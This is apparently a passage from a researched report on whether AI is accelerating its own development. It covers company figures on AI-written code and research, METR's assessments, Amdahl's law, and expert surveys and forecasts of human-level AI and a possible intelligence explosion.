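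Interruptions of a few weeks hardly affect a forecast for 2046, and they may shift a forecast for 2028 by less than their own length, because companies can keep buying chips and developing algorithms in the meantime. A long pause that covered every leading company could delay the date by as much as its supporters wanted. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary worldwide slowdown. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not. Trends in benchmark scores can't show which side will prevail, so an unconditional date also requires a political forecast.

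## What is observed when AI is used to build AI

Most forecasts rely on trends in test results, but several companies now use AI heavily in their own research and have begun to publish figures about it. These figures bear more directly on whether a self-improvement loop has started. Such a loop has three requirements: AI must do a growing share of the research, this must speed up overall progress beyond what more chips or staff would explain, and the better AI that results must speed up research again. There is strong evidence that AI does a growing share of the work. One outside investigation gives fairly good evidence of a speed-up at one company, and there is very little evidence yet about feedback.

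### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. This figure is the share of production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude, and it is somewhat conservative because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included. Neither figure measures research, since a line that a researcher specified in detail counts the same as one that Claude wrote after working out for itself what to build.

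Anthropic has since tried to measure the research more directly with its R&D Automation Index, presented in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no person involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes AL3 as AI doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

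"Leads" suggests more independence than the definition requires, since a person still sets the task and oversees it. Anthropic also measured itself, using its own models to rate the work from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work. The models might overrate AI's part in a project, for instance if people made the important decisions in unrecorded conversations. A steady bias of that kind would inflate the 26% figure but wouldn't easily explain a rise from under 1% in six months.

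OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system can meet this definition without succeeding often. By OpenAI's own count, its agents completed only 35% of tasks of four to eight hours in October. In the six months before the announcement, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks of that length. High-level planning was a minimal part of what the agents wrote.

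OpenAI and Anthropic also count the hours their agents work. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that the hours of interactive agents outnumbered employees' hours there by six to one. An hour of agent time at OpenAI is probably worth less than an hour of a researcher's, because the agents often fail at longer tasks. If the two were equal, OpenAI would have gained the equivalent of three extra researchers for each one it employs.

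### Why the whole speeds up less than its parts

AI can do most of the work in a laboratory without making the laboratory much faster. Suppose that a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before. The whole then goes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster, a result that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If 80% of the work becomes ten times faster, the whole goes 1/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6 times faster. People would then spend about 71% of the total time on the fifth of the work that AI hadn't touched.

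The same formula gives a rough idea of what Anthropic's index could mean for the speed of research, assuming its percentages reflect how long the work would take people. If the 26% that Claude leads took no time and nothing else changed, research would go 1.35 times faster. In a more realistic case, the work Claude leads might go five times faster and the 64% on which it collaborates 1.5 times faster, while the last 10% stayed the same. Research would then go about 1.7 times faster. The speedups for each type of work are invented, but the example shows that AI could take part in 90% of a company's research without doubling its pace.

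Both companies describe bottlenecks of this kind. Anthropic found that once Claude was producing far more code, people couldn't review it fast enough. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort, and it names computing power as another limit. Its experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company had also acquired much more computing power since 2025, so its agents alone don't explain the record.

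People use AI to do their existing work faster, but also to do jobs they would otherwise have skipped. Amdahl's law accounts only for the first use. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce one class of software errors at Anthropic. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic presents them as work that wouldn't have happened without Claude, so they didn't speed up the development of its next model by four years.

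### What trials and outside studies have found

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR recruited 16 developers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. The developers chose 246 real tasks from those projects, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed for each one. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they actually took 19% longer when they could use it.

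The finding that AI slowed developers down is now out of date. The developers in that trial mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and they knew their code so well that an assistant had little to add. In February 2026, METR released data from a follow-up in which developers from the first trial needed about 18% less time with AI, though the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits needed about 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both figures probably understate the time saved, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and others held back the tasks for which they most wanted it.

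The finding about self-assessment has held up better. Developers who thought they were working at 1.25 times their normal speed were working at 0.84 times, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Nobody knows whether people at AI companies misjudge themselves to the same degree, but the gap is a good reason to distrust surveys, including METR's own. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025 and twofold a year later. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they had the trial in mind.

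Faster coding doesn't necessarily lead to more finished software. MIT Sloan reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match. Some of the extra code may have improved the software without adding releases. Still, the gap is roughly what one would expect if writing code had been only one of several things slowing developers down.

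In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one of the cases with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers may be harsh judges of someone else's answer to their own question.

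Anthropic obtained a much more impressive result in April. It had a group of agents work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. On the scale used, 0% is the weak model's performance and 100% is the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power, and designed every experiment themselves. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

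The two studies are compatible because Anthropic's agents had to raise a score, while those of Kirgis and colleagues had to produce work that experts would accept. AI now does extremely well when someone has defined success in advance. In another of Anthropic's tests, a model has to make a small training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic warns against reading these numbers as real-world training speed-ups, since they depend heavily on how much the starting program can be improved.

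Progress on judgement is harder to interpret. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and had its models suggest what to do next. A second model, which could see how the session ended, rated the AI's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time for Anthropic's best model of November 2025 and 64% for Mythos Preview. But at 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a good choice, it rated the AI's suggestion better only about 20% of the time. Researchers can't tell in advance whether they are about to take a wrong turn, so always taking the AI's advice would help them at some points and hurt them at others.

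Anthropic replies that judgement may matter less than it seems, because breakthroughs such as the transformer are years apart and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it. This describes much of AI research fairly well, and Claude is good at such work. But Anthropic also says that a person still has to decide which problems matter and which results to trust. By Amdahl's law, the time those decisions take limits how much AI can speed up the research as a whole.

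### How much faster progress has become

Estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic range from less than twofold to twelvefold, depending mostly on what they measure. The highest estimates come from employees. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. By October, according to The Indian Express, users of the company's most capable internal model were reporting a speed-up of about 12 times in informal polls and interviews. Infobae reports that METR treated the Slack polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

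In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Assuming each line was as good and as concise as before, Kwa (2026) found that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output under every economic model he tried. Others at METR disagree with him, and his assumption is strong, since AI may use more lines to do the same job and people may ask for less valuable code when getting it takes so little effort.

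Anthropic's formal estimates are lower, and outsiders have questioned them too. METR (2026) reviewed the research and development section of Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the staff survey gave little evidence about the overall risk and that the argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. Anthropic's public August report put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that an unpublished version was less definite. That version's central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators.

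In September, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5x. The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra, who did not claim to speak for Anthropic, thinks the company has already crossed it, based on her reading of the policy and of METR's later findings.

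Those findings come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which led several forecasters to bring their dates forward. METR estimates that Anthropic's index scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the investigators examined data on performance, computing power and staffing, read employee surveys and interviewed about 15 people. They tentatively attribute about 80% of the acceleration to AI. They are confident that faster growth in training compute, the most obvious alternative explanation, did not cause the acceleration.

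The effect of AI is therefore smaller than the headline figure of 1.9. Without the 80% of the extra 0.9 attributed to AI, the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one, so AI makes Anthropic roughly 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The AI Futures Project's figure of 1.7 comes from the same findings. When METR included models from other companies, the total acceleration fell to 1.4. If AI still accounted for 80% of the increase, it would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.3.

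A jump in one company's scores has other possible explanations. After a sharp rise in the spring of 2026, Todd pointed out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the rise depended on a single data point, and that Anthropic had been behind on Epoch's index and might have caught up, or might have made an unusually large increase in training compute. The trend no longer depends on one model, because METR's data include three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. But much of the case for acceleration now depends on systems the public can't test. Zvi notes that someone who looked only at released models could still see one jump, at Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged rate.

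Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning either. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Even people who saw that evidence were often unsure how to interpret it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the cuts make the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He may well be right, but the public then has to rely on METR's judgement.

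OpenAI has published a measure that may avoid one weakness of METR's estimate, its dependence on tasks with clear answers. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes tracking how well models predict text they haven't seen in training. The measure, log-perplexity, is lower when predictions are better. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and recent models have gone below 0.8. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, it changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then improved substantially from GPT-5.3 onwards.

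This looks like an acceleration at a second company, but it is weak evidence that AI caused the acceleration. A model's score depends on its size and data as well as the quality of the research, and Pachocki's graph doesn't separate these factors. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of test text. Relying on one measure can also mislead. OpenAI's models became far more useful during the curve's long flat stretch, mainly because of reasoning and other training that came after the stage log-perplexity measures.

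### Whether the speed-up feeds back

In September 2026, Dario Amodei said his first reason for wanting the industry to slow down was AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI, which he said had already sped up progress. METR's findings largely support that claim for Anthropic. But a company that adopts tools that make it 1.6 times as fast, and then stays at that speed, hasn't started an intelligence explosion, which would require its pace to keep increasing.

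METR's main estimate doesn't show whether the rate rose once or is still rising. It compares the average rate since October 2025 with the average rate before, and either pattern could give a ratio of 1.9. Other parts of the assessment suggest that the effect is growing. METR thinks that AI's contribution has increased over time and that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It also sees no obvious bottleneck for the coming year, though its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

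Some of the growth must come from people learning to use the tools. Until June 2026, agents at OpenAI worked fewer hours in total than its researchers did, and by mid-August they worked about three times as many. Researchers were probably running more agents at once and trusting them with more, since the agents are unlikely to have become three times as capable in so short a time. The rise in Claude's share of Anthropic's research may have a similar explanation. This kind of growth can be very fast, but it slows once everyone uses agents for everything the agents can do. Feedback would require the models themselves to improve because earlier models had helped to build them.

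In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues assessed the loops directly and judged that they were strengthening but "not currently strong enough" to sustain an explosion. METR's assessment, published later, might have raised their estimate somewhat. It probably would not have reversed their conclusion, because METR found that research at Anthropic still advanced mainly through people working with AI's help, with only some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

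Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), he read OpenAI's record on real research tasks as flat. This is the right kind of data to examine, because agents that were rapidly improving the research process should get visibly better at research tasks. The success rates of OpenAI's agents rose between March and October, which weakens his reading, but the length of task they could complete 80% of the time hardly changed. People can stop checking an agent's work only when it rarely fails, so Naam's doubts still apply to whether AI could improve AI without human checks.

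Continued acceleration through 2027 wouldn't settle the matter either. While people still do some of the research, each task that AI takes over speeds up the whole, even if the returns to research effort, r, are below 1. That source of acceleration ends when no tasks are left to automate, and it won't be clear until then whether progress speeds up or fades. In the meantime, a company could learn more by withholding its newest model from randomly chosen research teams for a few months and comparing their results with those of its other teams. Repeating the experiment with each new model could show whether the gain from AI was growing for teams that already used it fully. METR had trouble finding developers willing to work without AI, which suggests that few teams would volunteer.

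## Surveys, forecasting panels and prediction platforms

Benchmarks and company records cover the parts of AI progress that are easy to count. Researchers who forecast a date can also consider parts that are hard to count, such as how often an AI's research ideas are good, but nobody else can check their reasoning. Most surveys of these researchers cover human-level AI, and very few cover a singularity. The dates they give therefore support the twenty-year claim only if human-level AI would lead to a singularity fairly soon.

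### Researchers' dates for human-level AI

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of four groups conducted in 2012 and 2013. The survey received answers from 43 of 88 participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 72 of 111 people at two Oxford meetings on artificial general intelligence (AGI, another name for human-level AI), 26 of about 250 members of the Greek AI association, and 29 of the 100 most-cited authors in the field. The overall response rate was 31%.

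Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire asked by what years there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Among the most-cited researchers, the median for a 50% chance was 2050. These medians leave out people who answered "never", as 28 did for the 90% chance, so 2075 is somewhat too early as a summary of what all respondents thought.

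The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. It asks researchers who have published at leading AI venues when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents are asked to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. According to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, 352 people took part in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the latest round. The combined forecast reached a 50% probability at 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round.

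AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026, so the answers don't reflect AI systems released in 2025 or 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, then removed people it had invited by mistake.

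Respondents to both surveys were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. A world war would break that assumption, and a long government-imposed pause might. The survey dates are therefore conditional, as are the AI Futures Project's forecasts.

### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the 2022 persuasion tournament, regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and superforecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's answers from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

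Under the panel's demanding definition, AGI must be on sale and must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The Institute asked for the chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and for the year in which they will agree if so. The median expert gave an 80% chance and a conditional median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

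A reader who sees only "median 2050" may think the experts gave AGI a 50% chance by then. The actual figure is closer to

0.80 × 0.50 = 40%

The end of 2046 is about seven-elevenths of the way from 2039 to 2050. If the probability rises evenly between those years, the conditional chance by the end of 2046 is 41%, and the overall chance is 0.80 × 0.41, or about 33%. The superforecasters' answers imply 40% by 2047, so slightly less by 2046.

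This calculation is only approximate, because the median of a set of products can differ from the product of the medians. Suppose three panelists give 80%, 40% and 95% for AGI before 2100, and 20%, 50% and 90% for its arrival by 2050 if it comes at all. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panelists' individual chances of AGI by 2050 are 16%, 20% and about 86%, with a median of 20%. To get the right figure, the Institute would have to multiply each panelist's two answers and then take the median.

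The question also concerns a future vote, so panelists had to predict their colleagues' judgments as well as the technology. If their colleagues were slow to accept that AGI had arrived, the date would be later than AGI's actual arrival. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch announcement, an earlier report made a similar mistake by presenting a forecast of panelists' future opinions as the probability of the event itself. The Institute corrected the wording after critics pointed this out.

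Automated AI research, the first link in the chain, may also arrive before the panel's AGI date. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Panelists apparently expect AI to take much longer to beat skilled professionals at everything from tax law to teaching. A company could automate AI research before then, so the chance that automated research arrives in time could be higher than the 33%.

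### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts and build a public record of accuracy. On its question list of 26 July 2026, the median date for the first general AI system was October 2032, among about 1,900 forecasters. The median for "weakly general AI" was August 2028, among about 1,800. In August 2022 the site's median for AGI was 2041, according to McAleese, so the forecast has moved about nine years earlier in four years.

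The harder Metaculus question requires a single system to pass a long adversarial conversation test, do well on tests of knowledge and programming, and assemble a complicated model car when connected to suitable robotic parts. The easier question uses an older list of tests that includes a college-entrance mathematics exam and a 1984 video game.

Comparing Metaculus with the panel requires the year in which the panel's overall probability reaches 50%. The panel gave only an 80% chance before 2100, so the conditional probability must reach 0.50/0.80, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the 50% mark in 2050 and the 75% mark in 2065, which gives a year of about 2057. The two forecasts are therefore about 25 years apart.

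| Source | Respondents | Response rate | Event | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people in four groups | 31% | AI does most professions as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 published AI researchers | 10% | AI can do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, same survey | As above | 10% | Every occupation can be automated | 2098 |
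| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AI experts on a standing panel | Not given | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | About 2057, by the calculation above |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | About 1,900 users | Open to anyone | One system passes a list of tests, including a robotic one | October 2032 |

Metaculus's definition includes some physical work and the panel's includes none, so neither is harder in every respect. But passing a fixed list of tests is probably much easier than outperforming a 90th-percentile professional in every office occupation. The forecasters also differ, because Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, and those who follow AI closely enough to forecast it may already expect rapid progress. Unless the same people answer both questions, there is no way to tell how much of the 25-year gap comes from each cause.

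### Questions that come close to a singularity

Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that human-level AI exists and estimate the probability that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within thirty years. The median answers were 10% and 75%. The most-cited authors gave lower estimates of 5% and 50%, while participants in the AGI meetings gave 15% and 90%.

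Of the two answers, the two-year one is closer to an intelligence explosion. Combined with the 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040, it gives about a 5% chance that human-level AI arrives by then and superintelligence follows within two years. This estimate has the same problem as multiplying the panel's medians, and the opinions are now very old, but it is far below the 50% that a table would show if it treated the date for human-level AI as the date for a singularity.

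McAleese's summary of the survey leaves out the condition and lists a 75% chance of superintelligence by 2070, apparently by adding thirty years to 2040. That would be right if human-level AI were certain to arrive in 2040, but respondents gave it only a 50% chance by then. If it arrived in 2060, only ten years would be left to reach superintelligence by 2070, so their answers imply a lower figure for that date.

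AI Impacts asks about an intelligence explosion more directly. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on its first survey, lists three questions on the subject. One presents the argument that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that the median respondent in the 2022 round thought there was an "about even chance" that this argument was broadly correct.

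This is the best survey evidence on whether the loop would accelerate, and it shows that published researchers take the idea seriously. But agreeing that an argument is broadly correct is weaker than predicting the event, and the question has no calendar deadline. The combined forecast date for human-level AI in that round was 2059. If respondents gave human-level AI less than a 50% chance by 2046 and thought the argument about as likely as not to hold, the chance of both happening by 2046 would be below about one in four.

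The other two questions concern the thirty years after human-level AI. In 2022 the median respondent gave an 80% chance that AI would dramatically speed up technological progress worldwide in that period, for example tenfold, and a 60% chance that machines would become vastly better than people at all professions. Someone who expected a slow transition lasting 25 years could give the same answers as someone who expected an explosion in six months.

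The 2026 panel forecast the size of AI's impact rather than its speed. It used a scale on which Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave AI an 11% chance of reaching Level 10 by 2040, and superforecasters gave it 8.5%. Many people use "singularity" to mean an event on that scale. But such an event could happen gradually, and an intelligence explosion confined to a few laboratories might not have had that large an effect by 2040.

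Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a small poll of 103 AI researchers by the technology site Cybernews, conducted between 1 and 9 October 2026. Cybernews asked about self-improving AI, described as AI that helps to create a better version of itself, which then continues the process with little human involvement. About 26% said it already existed, 21% expected it within two years and 35% within three to 25 years. Only 3% said it would never happen.

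The poll is useful mainly as a warning that a loose definition can produce wide agreement. More than four-fifths of the researchers appear to accept something close to the twenty-year claim, but the poll's description doesn't require progress to accelerate or define "little" human involvement. Only about 6% thought superintelligence already existed, so most of those who believe self-improvement has begun evidently don't think it has led to an explosion.

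### What moves the answers

In the AI Impacts surveys, the forecast date depends most on whether the question asks about tasks or occupations. In the latest round, researchers gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task by 2042 and of automating every occupation by 2098. The gap was larger in the 2023 survey, for which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

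These answers are very hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should also be able to do every occupation. Respondents may think of "every task" as a list of things that computers are steadily getting better at, but picture a surgeon or a priest when asked about "every occupation". AI Impacts says it isn't clear why the difference is so large. Until someone finds out, quoting 2042 alone as the researchers' date gives a misleading impression of agreement.

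Forecasts also depend on whether a survey asks for a year or a probability. Some respondents give the year in which an event reaches a stated probability, such as 50%. Others give the probability that it will happen within a stated number of years, such as twenty. AI Impacts found that the second version produces later dates, so it assigns people to one version at random, fits a curve to each person's answers and combines the curves. The year 2042 therefore reflects both versions, while a risk table that asks for a probability "within twenty years" uses only the version that produces later dates.

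Selection bias is a more familiar problem. The largest group in Müller and Bostrom's survey came from the AGI meetings, whose participants had chosen to work on or discuss the subject. Toby Walsh points out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts, those from the list of most-cited authors. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time.

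Müller and Bostrom tried to find out whether the people who hadn't replied to their survey were more sceptical. They pressed 28 of them by email and got three answers, which gave no sign of later forecast dates. Three answers are far too few to settle the question, especially as the strongest sceptics were probably the least likely to reply.

Two older polls show how much forecasts can depend on who is polled. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI, 100 of 123 participants said that machines would take more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do it. Three years later, 21 participants in an AGI conference gave a median estimate of 2045 for AI capable of research worthy of a Nobel Prize. The questions were different, but that can hardly explain the whole gap.

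AI Impacts has done more than most to limit this bias. It pays participants and sends a vague invitation that doesn't mention risk. Its *FAQ* reports that about 95% of the people who began the 2023 survey finished it. The response rate that year was 15%. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to reply and expected human-level AI earlier, so their under-representation probably made the combined date slightly too late. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented too, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to invite. These researchers know the most about the newest systems, but their careers, and often the value of their shares, depend on those systems.

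Following the same people over time avoids some of these problems. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a separate survey from 2019, found a 50% date of 2060 across all respondents, but among those who had also answered in 2016, the date moved later, from 2062 to 2076. The group was small and the change wasn't statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that researchers had become more doubtful. The comparison does show that a shift between two surveys can come partly from a change in who answered. AI Impacts expanded its list from two publication venues to six in 2023, the year of its largest shift, although the release of ChatGPT between the two rounds is more likely to be the main cause.

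A median also doesn't show how much respondents disagree. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 panel, in which a quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave it at most 30%. The same review stresses that expertise in AI is different from a record of predicting AGI, which nobody has. Superforecasters have forecasting records, but *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that most of them earned the title by being among the most accurate 2% in a tournament on world politics.

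### How bad researchers expect the outcome to be

AI Impacts also asks about harm. In its 2016 and 2022 surveys, the median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 5%, the figure Willis and colleagues cite. In 2022 it added questions about human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median for the general version of the question was 5% in 2023 and 10% in the latest round, when the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, and 26% gave at least 25%.

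These figures don't seem to result from people concerned about AI safety being more likely to reply. In 2023, respondents who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. However, asking directly about extinction may make people take it more seriously. Portfolio cites another survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. The two results are compatible, since someone can think a disaster has a 10% chance and still worry more about misinformation this year.

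Public accounts often describe the survey question too narrowly. On TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described the median view as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The question also covers futures in which everyone survives but humanity permanently loses power. Its general version has no deadline and doesn't mention a singularity, so the 10% doesn't estimate the chance of a catastrophe by 2046 or the chance of one given a singularity.

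### Individuals as witnesses

Well-known individuals get far more attention than surveys, and some of them have seen systems that survey respondents haven't. Their statements can be informed and sincere, but they are best treated as testimony rather than measurement. In September 2026 the safety researcher Paul Christiano said he saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. He plainly thinks the danger is close, but "very near term" is too vague to convert into a year.

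Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC in September that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade didn't seem unreasonable, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He also said that nobody knows how to make the estimate. For AI to kill everyone in that time, AI far more capable than today's would probably have to arrive by 2036. Yoshua Bengio, quoted in the same article, once thought such AI was decades or centuries away and now says it might take only a few years.

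A forecast's time frame can easily change when someone repeats it. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, gave a more than 10% chance of human extinction from AI "within the next decade", or by about 2036. The summary at the top of the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) shortens this to "this decade", which ends about six years earlier, although the article itself gives the longer period.

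Company leaders tend to give early dates or suggest that the milestone has arrived. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave about a 30% chance by 2027, and roughly 60% by the end of 2028, that an AI would build its own successor with no human involvement. His forecast is unusually useful because it gives both dates and probabilities for the first step toward a singularity. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the model might mark the start of the AGI era, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. Both men see their companies' internal results, but they also benefit when investors believe that AI is about to become much more powerful.

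Employees who warn the public are also a selected group. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research with twelve current and former staff of leading AI companies. Palisade says the group isn't representative. It found people through its own contacts, safety teams are over-represented, and those with something to say were more willing to appear.

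The best-known sceptics disagree with one another about as much as they do with the optimists. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Dwarkesh Patel in a 2025 interview that AGI was about a decade away, which was late by his industry's standards but well within twenty years. Yann LeCun's and Gary Marcus's objections to today's methods don't imply a date by themselves. LeCun also thinks people exaggerate the danger of an AI takeover, and TVW quotes him as calling centralised control of AI "the biggest danger".

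The most useful personal forecasts define the event and spread the probability over several dates. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the writer Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He separately gives a 50% chance that employers would take less than ten years to use it for half of those jobs. His forecast dates only the first step, AGI. He says he doesn't know how fast recursive self-improvement would go, and doesn't think anyone else does either.

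## How earlier forecasts turned out

People have published dates for human-level AI since the 1950s. Many of those dates have passed, and the best-known failed forecasts were far too early. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work a man can do". No machine could do that by 1985, and none can today. The wiki *Timeline of AI timelines* lists Simon's forecast and another from the same year, in which I. J. Good gave a date of 2000.

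Optimists and sceptics both made mistakes. In a talk on the history of AI forecasts, Armstrong says the participants in the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched the field, expected a few months' work to produce something close to human-level AI. In 1965, Hubert Dreyfus claimed that AI had nearly reached its limit. He was badly wrong, as was Simon, who made his forecast the same year.

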